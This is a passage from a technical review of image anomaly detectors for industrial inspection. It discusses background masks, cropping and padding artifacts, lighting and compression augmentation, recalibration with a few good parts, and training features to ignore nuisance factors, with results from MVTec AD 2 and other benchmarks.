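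Masking probably helps more on a factory floor than on MVTec AD, because factory backgrounds get dirtier than those in the benchmark's photographs. However, Roth and colleagues warn that their score maps for the same images exaggerate background scores in some cases, because they scaled each map to the threshold before displaying it.

### Defects in the strip that a crop removes

Like several earlier detectors, PatchCore shrinks each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and crops it to the central 224 by 224. This removes 16 pixels from each side, or 23% of the image's area. On a photograph originally 1,024 pixels wide, the removed strip would be 64 pixels deep.

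If defects were tiny and equally likely to occur anywhere, about 295 of the 1,258 defective test images would have their defect entirely inside that strip. Real defects are larger and often extend further in, so the expected number is lower. Still, Roth and colleagues attribute only one of their 23 misses to cropping. Nearly all the defects in MVTec AD must lie at least partly within the central area, so cropping hardly lowers scores on the benchmark. A mill that photographs cloth filling the whole frame has no reason to expect its defects to be concentrated in the central area.

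*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a comparison of industrial detectors, leaves out centre cropping because it relies on the "potentially dangerous assumption" that defects never occur near the edge, even though cropping may improve results on the common datasets. This objection seems right, especially for a comparison meant to guide purchases. Roth and colleagues varied the image size, the network and the size of the patch neighbourhood, but not the crop, so it is unclear how much of PatchCore's AUROC depends on it. Pixel-level results may hide the problem completely, because if an evaluation crops the ground-truth masks along with the photographs, defects in the cropped-out border don't count as misses.

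### Border responses that survive a crop

Cropping also fails to remove an artifact that the network itself creates. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each output is a weighted sum of a pixel and its neighbours. A pixel at the edge has no neighbours on one side, so most networks fill the gap with zeros (zero padding).

A filter that subtracts the left neighbour from the right neighbour responds to vertical edges. On a row of pixels that all have the value 5, its output is 5 − 5 = 0 everywhere inside the row. At the first pixel the left neighbour is a padded zero, so the output is 5 − 0 = 5, a strong edge that isn't on the product. Cropping two pixels off each end of the row doesn't help, because the network pads the shorter row with zeros too, and the false edge appears at the new ends.

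The effect also spreads inwards, usually weakening as it goes. Each further filter three positions wide carries it one position deeper. Once the network has shrunk the image by a factor of eight, one position corresponds to eight pixels, so four such layers carry the effect 32 pixels into the image, twice the depth of the strip that PatchCore removes.

Padding doesn't necessarily cause false alarms, because the normal training images have the same false edges, so PatchCore's memory bank contains border patches that match those of a new good part. Errors become more likely when something else changes. If a brighter lamp raises every pixel in the row from 5 to 8, the filter's output stays at 0 inside the row but rises from 5 to 8 at the border. The detector could then respond at the border to a lighting change that this filter ignores elsewhere.

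The remedy is to discard the outer positions after the network has computed them. This keeps the whole product covered if the photograph includes a wide margin around it, but otherwise it loses coverage just as a crop does. The mask ablations described below don't separate the effect of padding from that of ordinary background, so the size of the padding effect in anomaly detectors is uncertain.

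*Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning based Image Completion* (2018) discards border scores for a different reason. Its detector cuts a 32 by 32 pixel hole from the middle of a 128 by 128 pixel patch, uses a network to fill it, and compares the result with the real surface. When a defect lay near the edge of the hole, the network tended to extend the defect into it, so the filled-in surface resembled the defective one and the error was too small. The detector therefore counts the error only in the central 24 by 24 pixels.

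The counted pixels make up 56% of the hole. The holes therefore have to overlap to cover a whole surface, which takes about 1.8 times as many patches. The outermost 52 pixels on each side of the full image cannot fall in the counted area unless the image is extended.

Cropping can remove border artifacts that exist before the crop. In the same detector, random transformations of the training patches leave artifacts at their edges, so the software transforms a larger patch and then crops it to size. Cropping doesn't remove artifacts from zero padding, which happens inside the network, after the crop.

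Cutting an image into tiles creates new borders inside it. In *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya (2023) describe a CERN system that looks for scratches and dust on silicon sensors. It divides each microscope image into tiles of 160 by 160 pixels and can miss a defect on or near a line between tiles. They propose rechecking each image that passes, with the grid shifted by half a tile.

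### How to make a mask

A mask has to follow the product's outline, and hardly any inspection dataset includes outlines. To find the background, which is usually a black plastic sheet, CERN's system uses a small classifier trained on 347,833 tiles labelled as sensor and 20,183 labelled as background. The classifier reached a test accuracy of over 99%, and the system ignores any anomaly in a tile classified as background.

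*Multi-Flow* (Kruse and Rosenhahn, 2025) avoids labelling by using MVANet, an existing network that separates objects from their surroundings. The detector inspects products from five camera angles. It is a normalizing flow, a network that learns how probable each image feature is among normal products and gives improbable features high scores. The software fills any holes in MVANet's mask, so that openings inside the outline count as part of the product. It then widens (dilates) the mask with an 8 by 8 window to get a single region that covers the whole object.

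Finally, the software shrinks the mask to the detector's 24 by 24 feature grid, where each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the input image. The flow trains only on the cells inside the mask. Since the pretrained network computes the features from the full photograph, cells near the outline still contain some information about the background.

*Target before Shooting* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Cascade Patch Retrieval, a detector that learns its own mask without any annotation. Like PatchCore, it compares test patches with normal ones, but it first picks the ten normal images most similar to the test image and then searches them only near each test patch's position.

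To train the mask, the software sorts the patch features of the normal images into 12 groups. The group most common at the image edges is probably background, so edge patches in that group become the background examples. Centre patches outside that group become the product examples. A very small classifier learns to tell the two apart and gives each position a confidence score between background and product.

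At each position, the detector takes the highest confidence that the product is present in the test image or any of its ten normal neighbours, and multiplies the anomaly score by it. If a corner of the product has broken off, the confidence there is still high in the normal neighbours, so the detector keeps the corner's anomaly score. This should work as long as the neighbours show the product in the same pose.

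The system in *RADIOlogy* (Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau, 2026) needs no learned mask. It uses a vision-language model to compare each image patch with phrases such as "flawless" or "with defect". It is not an anomaly detector in the usual sense, because it is not trained on normal images of the product.

The software builds the mask from colour alone. It takes the median colour of a band along the image border and measures each pixel's distance from that colour. Otsu's method, a standard automatic way to choose a threshold, then splits the distances into the two groups with the least variation within them. For six pixels with distances of 2, 4, 6, 90, 100 and 110, the split falls between 6 and 90, so the last three pixels are classed as product. The software keeps every patch that contains at least one product pixel and gives all other patches the lowest score in the image.

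Otsu's method always produces a split, even when there is nothing to separate. On a wooden board that fills the frame, the six distances might be 20, 24, 28, 32, 36 and 40. The method splits them in the middle and labels half the board as background, along with any defect there. To prevent this, the system compares the whole image with words such as "object" and "thing" on one side and "surface" and "texture" on the other. If the image doesn't match the first group strongly enough relative to the second, the system switches the mask off. Cascade Patch Retrieval has the same problem with textures, so Li, Hu and colleagues disable the mask for those categories by hand.

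### Results with and without a mask

All three papers compare results with and without the mask. They report AUROC for whole images and two measures of how well the score map locates a defect. Pixel AUROC is computed over individual pixels. Region overlap measures how much of each defect the map covers, weighting small and large defects equally. In the table, the first number is the result without the mask and the second is with it.

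| Detector and data | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Flow, 30 products | 85.00 → 90.27 | 97.29 → 96.47 | about the same |
| Cascade Patch Retrieval, MVTec AD, pretrained features only | 94.8 → 94.9 | 98.6 → 98.3 | 94.9 → 93.0 |
| Cascade Patch Retrieval, MVTec AD, with trained local features | 98.6 → 99.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 95.3 → 97.2 |
| RADIOlogy, seven industrial datasets | no effect | 92.8 → 95.2 | 82.8 → 85.9 |

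Multi-Flow's gain of more than five points is by far the largest in whole-image detection. Kruse and Rosenhahn tested it on Real-IAD, a dataset of 30 products with about 3,000 normal and 1,700 defective images each. They suggest that it improved because dust and other background distractions no longer interfere with detection. Its scoring method probably matters too. Multi-Flow takes the highest value in the score map, so a single speck has more weight than in Cascade Patch Retrieval, which adds up the 512 highest values.

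Multi-Flow's ranking also depends on the mask. It ranks first with the mask, but its score of 85.00 without it would place it below five of the eight other detectors in the paper, including PatchCore at 89.4. Kruse and Rosenhahn took the other detectors' results from the paper that introduced Real-IAD and didn't rerun those detectors with their mask. PatchCore might gain just as much from it, and Multi-Flow's lead of less than one point could easily disappear.

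Kruse and Rosenhahn think pixel AUROC fell because the mask also discards useful information. A feature cell just outside the outline draws on a wide area and still carries information about the product. They recommend the mask anyway because it prevents a detector from succeeding through uncontrolled features of the background. That is a good reason to accept a small loss, although here the background appears to have hurt detection more than it helped.

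In Cascade Patch Retrieval, the mask's effect depends on the rest of the system. With pretrained features only, the mask left image AUROC almost unchanged and lowered both measures of the score map. After the detector had learned its own features for comparing patches, with artificial defects as training examples, the mask improved every measure. Average precision, a stricter measure of how well the map separates defective from normal pixels, rose from 69.1 to 72.0 in the first case and from 76.1 to 80.6 in the second. Li, Hu and colleagues describe an obvious upward trend as they add components, which overlooks the losses in the first case. They don't explain why the two cases differ, so the gain may not carry over to another detector.

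These averages include the five texture categories, where the mask is off, so any change comes from the ten object categories. The average change on those ten is 1.5 times the change shown in the table. For image AUROC with trained features, that is still only 0.6 points.

In RADIOlogy, applying the colour mask to every image raised pixel AUROC from 92.8 to 93.7, and letting the system switch the mask off for textures raised it further, to 95.2. The mask doesn't affect the score for a whole image, which is computed from a single summary of the full photograph, background included, so a stain on the table can disappear from the anomaly map and still raise the image's score.

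### What takes the artifact's place

None of the three papers tests the same products against a new background. The three masks would probably perform differently on a new conveyor belt. MVANet learned to separate many kinds of object from many surroundings, so it may still work. RADIOlogy's colour rule adapts to the colour along the border, but it could fail on a patterned belt.

Cascade Patch Retrieval looks the most vulnerable, because the classifier behind its mask learned what background looks like from the old belt. It might mistake an unfamiliar belt for product. The detector would then give full weight to high scores on the belt, so it would still rely on the background, but through the mask instead of the score. This is a prediction from the design, and the published results neither support it nor rule it out.

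The outline of the mask is another weak point. If the mask is too tight, it cuts off defects at the product's edge, such as a burr that sticks out. If it is too wide, it lets in the shadow and dust around the product. Dilation lets in some background to protect the edge, as does the rule in RADIOlogy that keeps any patch with even one product pixel. A mask that changes between images also adds variation, since the same speck may fall inside it in one image and outside it in the next. Kruse and Rosenhahn show masks that all look accurate, but they don't test how much the dilation width matters.

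Segmentation can also fail on defective products. Where a piece has broken off, the image shows the table, so a correct mask excludes the gap. Closing holes in the mask helps if the missing piece was in the middle, but not if it was a corner. Kruse and Rosenhahn describe this as a new but rare source of error and give no count. Real-IAD includes missing parts as a defect type, so they could have measured how often Multi-Flow misses these defects with and without the mask. Taking the highest confidence from the normal neighbours, as Cascade Patch Retrieval does, seems to handle this problem better, although Li, Hu and colleagues don't test it separately.

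The colour mask in RADIOlogy has a similar limit. It relies on the image border showing background, and Figueira and colleagues report that it fails when an off-centre product touches the border. The median colour may then be the product's, in which case the mask keeps the table and discards the product. They suggest using depth to separate the product from the table in future.

A mask cannot help with artifacts on the product itself, and CERN's system shows how much can remain. In 15 scans from regular use, it missed 12 defective images (2.5%) and raised false alarms on 6.25% of the normal ones (about 285 images). The system is partly supervised, because its autoencoder passes reconstruction errors to a classifier trained on labelled defects.

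According to Grönroos and colleagues, the false alarms tend to fall on cell numbers, the borders between cells, contact marks and the guard ring, a protective structure around the edge of the sensor. These features are all normal, but the autoencoder reconstructs several of them badly. They say their approach can't eliminate these errors because it ignores where on the sensor a tile comes from. Masking the guard ring would stop the false alarms there, but would also hide any scratch that crosses the ring.

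Only about 15% of the images in a typical scan show any background, so removing it could not have helped with the rest. The paper gives no result without the background classifier, so its effect is unknown even on the images that do show background. Changes in lighting also alter the sensors' colour in the photographs, and a mask can't correct that because the lamp lights both the sensor and the plastic sheet.

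## Randomizing lighting and compression during training

The usual way to handle changes in lighting is augmentation. Engineers also train the detector on copies of the normal images that they have brightened, darkened, blurred or compressed more heavily. The detector should then treat this variation as normal and give it a low anomaly score. The risk is that it may also miss real defects that look much like these alterations.

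### How altered copies enter each detector

In a memory-bank detector such as PatchCore, the altered copies of the training images add entries to the bank. Each added entry can lower a patch's distance to its nearest stored neighbour but never raise it, for both defective and good patches.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that multiplies the pixel values of its training images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate changes in exposure time. It keeps the bank at a fixed size by discarding patches that have many close neighbours, so altered and ordinary patches share the limited space.

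An autoencoder has to be trained with each altered copy as both the input and the target. If engineers brightened every input pixel by 30 but kept the original image as the target, the network would learn to undo the brightening. A good part under a brighter lamp would then differ from its reconstruction by 30 at every pixel and get a very high anomaly score.

In contrastive training, the copies supply more positive pairs. A positive pair consists of two altered versions of the same image, and training pushes their features together while pushing the features of different images apart. If the versions differ in brightness, the network learns features that hardly respond to brightness. A detector that measures distances between such features will then ignore much of a lighting change. (When a factory has recorded which lamp lit each image, training can use those labels instead, which is a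 different repair.)

### A stain that becomes normal

Suppose that the brightness of one spot on a good part has a standard deviation of 5, and that a stain lowers it by 20. The stain shifts the brightness by 20/5 = 4 standard deviations.

Now suppose the engineers shift the brightness of every training image by a random amount drawn uniformly from −30 to 30. This adds a variance of 30²/3 = 300 to the original 25, for a total of 325, so the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 18. The same stain now differs from the mean by only 20/18 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

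With a threshold at three standard deviations, the detector originally flagged any spot more than 15 away from the average and would have caught about 84% of such stains. After augmentation, the threshold is 54, and the detector would catch practically none of them under the usual lighting.

The loss is as large as it can be because this detector examines one spot at a time. A random brightness shift changes the whole image equally, so the difference between a spot and its surroundings stays the same. If the detector compared the spot with the average of many neighbouring spots, the standard deviation of that difference would still be about 5, and the stain would differ from normal by nearly 4 standard deviations. Deep features draw on a wide area of the image, so they can make such comparisons. The patches along a stain's edge also help, because no brightened or darkened copy of a good part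 contains that edge.

How much sensitivity a detector loses should therefore depend on the kind of defect:

| Defect | Resembles | Likely effect of augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole part faded or discoloured | A darker lamp or one of another colour | Large loss, since nothing in the image gives a contrast |
| Haze or clouding | Low contrast | Large loss if the augmentation varies contrast |
| Light scorch with a soft edge | A shadow | Some loss, more if the augmentation includes shadows |
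| Dark burn with a sharp edge | Little that a lamp does | Small loss |

These are predictions from the mechanism. The published results on augmentation mostly average over all defects in a product category, so a fall in sensitivity to discolouration could easily go unnoticed. MVTec AD contains colour defects on several products, and comparing scores on those defects with and without augmentation would be an easy way to test this.

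SuperADD's augmentation shows how close an alteration can come to a defect. According to the paper, Roming's team applies the random factor after normalising the image, which includes subtracting an average colour m. Multiplying by a factor c at that stage turns a pixel value p into

cp + (1 − c)m

This augmentation changes contrast. With c = 1.2, it makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker, whereas a longer exposure would brighten both. With c = 0.8, it mixes 20% of a mid-grey into the picture, which is also a simple way to simulate thin haze, so a slightly cloudy glass vial may well match one of the stored patches and be missed. Any such misses are too few to show in the totals, since SuperADD did better on vials than the six detectors that Roming and colleagues compared it with.

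### MVTec AD 2

The original MVTec AD has no test images with changed lighting. Its successor, introduced in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Several of the products are transparent or reflective, and some of the defects are extremely small.

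All training images are free of defects and share one regular lighting condition. MVTec provides a public test set, which covers every lighting condition and includes ground-truth masks. It also provides two private test sets that show the same scenes, one under regular lighting and the other under varied lighting, so the gap between a detector's results on the two measures the effect of lighting fairly directly. Each product has four to six lighting conditions, which *SuperAD* (2025) lists as regular, underexposed, overexposed and additional light sources.

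The varied set includes images from all of a product's lighting conditions, including the regular one. If the images are spread evenly across conditions, between a sixth and a quarter of them have the training lighting, so the gap somewhat understates the harm from unfamiliar light.

MVTec keeps the masks of both private sets on its server. For a 2025 competition on this dataset, the organisers limited each account to two submissions a week, which made it hard to tune a detector on the test data. They ranked detectors by pixel-level F1, so each team had to choose a threshold as well as produce a score map. Unlike AUROC, this metric can detect when all scores drift up or down together.

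*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the competition results along with those of seven standard detectors. The table shows some of these results, plus SuperADD's from its own paper. EfficientAD is built for speed, MSFlow is a normalizing flow, and reverse distillation trains one network to rebuild the features of another.

| Detector | F1, training lighting | F1, varied lighting | Share of F1 lost |
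|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Reverse distillation | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5% |

MSFlow was the best of the standard detectors under the training lighting, but it lost more than half of its F1 when the lighting varied. PatchCore's F1 was already so low under the training lighting that its relative drop means little. Reverse distillation lost a much smaller share of its F1 than EfficientAD and MSFlow did, so sensitivity to lighting also depends on the detector's design.

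INP-Former, a reconstruction detector, works out what normal looks like from the test image itself, so a darker image should give it a darker idea of normal. By default, it summarises each image with six prototypes, or typical patterns. When Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained this version on MVTec AD 2 in *Reproducing INP-Former*, its region overlap, measured at a low rate of false alarms, fell from 34.5 to 28.5 when the lighting varied. With a single prototype, the detector scored 37.1 under the training lighting and lost only 3.2 points. They trained each version only once and don't know why one prototype works better here. But the results suggest that comparing an image with itself reduces the effect of lighting without removing it.

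### What augmentation recovered

The best entries in the competition lost far less performance than EfficientAD or MSFlow, and Heckler-Kram and colleagues credit this partly to extensive augmentation of the training images. They consider the remaining gap a reason to explore augmentation further.

The table can't show how much augmentation contributed, because the winning entries also had larger pretrained networks, higher resolution and better ways of cleaning up the score map. ISVL combines INP-Former with Cascade Patch Retrieval, the detector that learns its own background mask. The organisers' summary of ISVL mentions tiling and clean-up but no lighting augmentation. Isolating the effect would require training one detector twice, with and without the altered copies, and changing nothing else.

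SuperADD comes closest to such a comparison, because it extends SuperAD, which ran on the same test sets. On fabric, SuperAD's F1 fell from 77.4 to 65.3 when the lighting varied, while SuperADD's fell only from 88.5 to 86.1. The average drop across all products shrank from 4.6 points to 3.1. But Roming's team also switched to a newer pretrained network, cut images into overlapping tiles and changed how the bank discards patches, and any of these could have helped.

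The repair failed on cans. SuperADD's F1 was 11.6 under the training lighting and 0.4 under varied lighting, compared with 17.3 and 1.9 for SuperAD. The defects on the cans are so fine that people can barely see them, and the metal is reflective. A lamp in a new position can move reflections, and it may also create new highlights or cast shadows. Multiplying all pixel values by a factor can't reproduce these changes. Global changes in brightness and contrast imitate a longer or shorter exposure reasonably well, but they imitate an additional light source poorly.

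SuperADD also did worse than SuperAD on sheet metal under both kinds of lighting (55.7 against 59.5 under the training lighting). Augmentation may have made it less sensitive to thin scratches, which Roming and colleagues list among its weaknesses. But the two detectors also choose their thresholds differently, which alone could explain the result. SuperAD picked the best threshold for each product using test images with known defects, while SuperADD sets its thresholds from normal training images alone, as a factory would have to.

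### Lighting that training did not include

A factory can't simulate every lighting change in advance, so a useful fix must also work on variations missing from the training set. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) tested this in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, using copies of the MVTec AD test images with altered brightness or contrast, or with added blur or noise.

They started from reverse distillation, which compresses the first network's features in a narrow middle layer before the second network rebuilds them.

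The simplest repair they tried was to train on images altered by AugMix, a standard augmentation method that chains and blends several random changes. They left out AugMix's brightness and contrast changes, because those overlapped with the test. They also developed their own method, generalized normality learning (GNL), which makes two altered copies of each normal image and adds two terms to the training objective:

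L = 0.9 L₀ + 0.05 L₁ + 0.05 L₂

Here L₀ is the original objective, L₁ penalises differences between the compressed middle-layer representations of the original image and its copies, and L₂ does the same for the last block of the second network. L₁ and L₂ pull versions of the same image together, as contrastive training does with positive pairs, but they don't push different images apart.

GNL also adjusts each test image. It picks a random normal training image, sorts the feature values of both images, and averages the values that have the same rank. If the test image has the values 2, 5 and 8 and the normal image has 1, 3 and 4, the adjusted values are 1.5, 4 and 6. The pattern within the image stays, but its range moves towards that of the training images. If a defect produced the 8, the adjustment also weakens the defect's signal.

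The table shows image AUROC, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Original images | Brightness | Contrast | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 98.6 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 90.1 |
| With AugMix | 96.3 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 91.0 |
| With GNL | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 94.1 |

Plain augmentation lowered the score on the original images by 2.3 points and raised the scores on contrast and noise by less than one point. On brightness it did worse than no augmentation. Cao and colleagues explain that the training images of one product are so alike that augmentation adds little useful variety, and that it also tends to produce images that amount to anomalies. Training on these images teaches the detector to treat some anomalies as normal, much as the random shifts did in the stain example. Augmentation may also have introduced a weakness to blur, which lowered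 the augmented detector's score but slightly raised the original detector's (in line with the gains from a blur layer).

GNL did better, raising AUROC under changed contrast from 94.1 to 97.5, while AUROC on the original images fell from 98.6 to 98.0. When Cao's team tested five increasing levels of contrast change, GNL's AUROC stayed stable at the three weakest and dropped to about 90 at the two strongest, where the competing methods lost 30 to 35 points. GNL reduced the reliance on contrast, but strong enough changes still caused errors.

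It is unclear how much of this gain extends to lighting not seen in training. The paper says the AugMix comparison excluded brightness and contrast, but for GNL it mentions only that shearing and shifting, which can make a good part look defective, were removed. If GNL's training copies varied in brightness and contrast, those two columns measure performance on changes it had already seen. GNL's 4-point gain on noise is better evidence that it handles unfamiliar changes, because noise differs from the alterations AugMix usually makes.

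The paper also doesn't show which half of GNL was responsible for the gains on industrial images. Cao and colleagues tested the halves separately only on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. There, adjusting the test images helped more than the extra training terms on paintings, but less on cartoons.

Cao and colleagues also report only AUROC, so the F1 figures on MVTec AD 2 are a better guide to detector performance in a factory with a fixed threshold.

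### Recalibrating with eight good parts

A factory can wait until the lighting changes and then photograph a few good parts under the new conditions, instead of guessing in advance which lighting will occur. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) needs at most eight such images, which someone has to check for defects. It corrects the features that pass between the network and the detector and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

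SPARC treats each position on the patch grid separately. It collects the features of the eight calibration images at that position, computes their average μ, and finds the directions in which they differ from it. Eight images can differ in at most seven directions. If the columns of V are these directions, SPARC corrects the feature f of a test image as follows:

f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

This replaces the part of f along those directions with the average and keeps the rest. SPARC applies the same correction to the stored training features and rebuilds the memory bank, so that all the features it compares have been corrected the same way.

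Suppose two calibration images, each described by two features, have the values (10, 4) and (14, 4). Their average is (12, 4), and they differ only in the first value. SPARC moves a good part under different lighting from (17, 4) to (12, 4), which lowers its anomaly score. It moves a defect from (17, 9) to (12, 9), where it is still visible. But a defect at (20, 4), which changes only the first value, also moves to (12, 4) and can no longer be detected. SPARC thus has the same weakness as augmentation, but only in directions in which real good parts differed.

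Han and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC does not remove a constant offset shared by all the images. In the example, if a new lamp adds 3 to the second value of every image, the shift goes into the calibration average. After correction, good parts are at (12, 7) and the training features are at (12, 4), so the difference of 3 remains. SPARC is therefore poorly suited to a permanent lamp change that affects every part equally, although this is the first case most factories would think of.

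The results are impressive for distinguishing good images from defective ones, but modest for locating defects. The table shows scores before and after the correction on MVTec AD 2 and on VisA, a dataset with no deliberate change in conditions. PaDiM models the normal features at each position as a bell curve. AnomalyDINO compares patches much as PatchCore does, but uses a newer pretrained network.

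| Detector | Image AUROC, MVTec AD 2 | Region overlap, MVTec AD 2 | Image AUROC, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6 | 42.8 → 45.7 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PaDiM | 59.9 → 81.6 | 41.0 → 47.5 | 89.3 → 89.6 |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 → 82.0 | 59.9 → 63.7 | 95.3 → 93.7 |

Part of SPARC's gain must come from having images of the new conditions, which the uncorrected detectors lacked. To check this, Han and colleagues gave the same eight images to other correction methods. Across three detectors on the two datasets with changed conditions, the best of these methods raised image AUROC by 1.8 points, compared with 12.9 for SPARC. However, one method that only updates the averages and spreads inside the network located defects slightly better than SPARC.

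The main experiment probably overstates SPARC's benefit. Han and colleagues took the calibration images from the test set, where the same physical scene can appear under several lights, so SPARC may have calibrated on a scene and then scored another photograph of it. When they removed every photograph of the calibration scenes, the gains in detection shrank, though most stayed positive, and the results for locating defects were mixed.

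The calibration images probably also came from several lighting conditions, since the publicly annotated test images do. That variation lets SPARC detect lighting as a difference between images. Images of eight parts photographed under one new lamp would vary much less in lighting.

SPARC also assumes that a given position shows the same part of the product in every image. Loose walnuts or grains of rice break this assumption because they lie in different places from one calibration image to the next. Han and colleagues warn that the correction can do harm when it removes such ordinary variation or part of a defect's signal.

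### Compression

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for stronger compression. With a step of 16, a pattern of strength 7 disappears and one of strength 9 becomes 16. Faint detail vanishes, and neighbouring blocks may no longer meet smoothly, which leaves a grid of faint edges.

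If a factory trains a detector on uncompressed images and later starts saving its photographs as JPEG files, the detector can score the block edges that compression adds as anomalies. Saving each normal training image at a random JPEG quality teaches the detector to accept these edges, but it can also hide faint defects. JPEG rounds the strength of each pattern in a block, and rounding to multiples of 16 can change that strength by up to 8. The detector learns to accept changes of that size, so it may miss a hairline scratch or a thin haze that is no stronger.

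Neither Cao and colleagues' four corruptions nor the lighting conditions of MVTec AD 2 test this. The closest evidence comes from added noise, which lowered reverse distillation's AUROC by 8.5 points without augmentation and left GNL about 4 points below its score on the original images. Unlike random noise, JPEG errors follow the block grid and the image content, so the gain may not carry over to JPEG compression.

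Better-known evidence on compression concerns supervised classifiers that detect AI-generated images, the subject of *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024). If most of the real training images are JPEG files and most of the generated ones are not, these classifiers can separate the two by compression alone. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal images, so compression can mislead it only if the compression changes after training. A factory that knows which quality setting its new software will use can avoid most of this problem by saving its normal images at that setting and retraining, which reduces sensitivity less than randomizing over many settings.

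## Training features to ignore a named nuisance

A factory often knows which camera took each photograph, and a research team usually knows which hospital supplied each tissue slide. Random augmentation doesn't use these records. The camera and the hospital are nuisance factors, properties that vary between inputs but should not affect the anomaly score. If every normal training image is labeled with the factor, engineers can train a network whose features carry no information about it, then score new images by distance in that feature space. They don't have to simulate the factor in software, which would be impractical for a change of hospital because the staining, equipment and patients all change together.

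Nuisance factors can also mislead anomaly detectors in particle physics. The talk *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* (2023) gives the example of jet mass, the mass of a spray of particles. Detectors that rely on it can flag known physics as anomalous or miss new physics.

### How Red PANDA trains its features

In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) proposed a detector that learns to ignore a named nuisance. The operator supplies normal images, each with one nuisance label, and does not need to describe any anomalies. The labels can be generated automatically. On a dataset of shoe pictures, CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, distinguished photographs from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

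The encoder f, which turns an image into features, starts as a pretrained network. Its training objective has three terms. The first is a contrastive loss:

L_con = log Σ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))), summed over pairs with nᵢ = nⱼ

Here sim is the similarity of two feature vectors and n is the nuisance label. Lowering this loss pushes apart only images with the same nuisance label. If the nuisance is the camera, the loss leaves out pairs of images from different cameras, because the network could push those apart by encoding the camera. Each camera's images spread out evenly over the whole feature space, so the cameras should end up with the same distribution of features.

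The second term pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image, much as ordinary contrastive training does. The third keeps the features from discarding too much. A second network, G, rebuilds the image from its features and its nuisance label, and the loss measures how far G(f(x), n) is from x. Because G receives the label directly, the features only need to contain the other information required to rebuild the image.

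Red PANDA then scores new images as other nearest-neighbour detectors do, but by distance in these trained features.

The camera can still affect an image's score even when two cameras have identical feature distributions. Suppose each camera photographs equal numbers of bolts and nuts. The network might map camera A's bolts and camera B's nuts to one point, and camera A's nuts and camera B's bolts to another. Nobody could then guess the camera from the features, but the same bolt would get different features from different cameras. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient for aligning images across cameras, and add that the images often do align in practice.

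### Unusual combinations that are still normal

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations of object and nuisance value from the training images. For example, one car model might never appear from the left, although other models do. In the test set, a left view of that car is a pseudo-anomaly, an unusual combination that the detector should treat as normal.

The experiments used three datasets. Cars3D shows car models from 24 camera angles, and SmallNORB shows toys from 18. In both, the angle is the nuisance and certain models or toys are the true anomalies. In Edges2Shoes, the nuisance is whether the picture is a photograph or a sketch, and slippers are the anomalies. Its training set has no photographs of sandals and no sketches of boots.

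The table's first AUROC compares true anomalies with all normal images, the second compares pseudo-anomalies with familiar normal images, and the third compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies. The first and third should be close to 1, and the second should be 0.5. DN2 is the 2020 nearest-neighbour detector with fixed pretrained features. The single-loss variant trains on all images with one contrastive loss, without the nuisance labels.

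| Dataset | Detector | True anomalies vs all normal | Pseudo-anomalies vs familiar | True vs pseudo-anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | DN2 | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D | Single-loss variant | 0.780 | 0.519 | 0.741 |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB | DN2 | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB | Single-loss variant | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.638 |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
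| Edges2Shoes | DN2 | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes | Single-loss variant | 0.567 | 0.642 | 0.510 |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

With Red PANDA, camera angle barely affects anomaly scores on Cars3D. The SmallNORB result is more impressive, because DN2 scored pseudo-anomalies above familiar toys in 82% of pairs and Red PANDA reduced this to 58%. MeanShifted, the strongest baseline on SmallNORB, also adapts pretrained features to the normal images. It detected true anomalies almost as well as Red PANDA (0.948 against 0.953), but it scored pseudo-anomalies above familiar toys in 87% of pairs. A benchmark without pseudo-anomalies might have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

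On the shoes, Red PANDA detected anomalies much better than the others but was more suspicious of pseudo-anomalies than DN2 was. DN2's lower figure isn't a sign of robustness, since it couldn't tell slippers from other shoes at all. Still, 0.711 is a long way from 0.5. (Cohen and colleagues write that the pseudo-anomalies scored higher than the true anomalies here, but a value of 0.719 in the last column means the opposite.)

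The missing combinations may explain this. The training photographs include boots but no sandals, and the sketches include sandals but no boots. A loss that makes the two distributions match could therefore push photographed boots towards sketched sandals. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the relevant properties to have fairly similar distributions for every nuisance value, and they expect it to perform much worse when there is little overlap.

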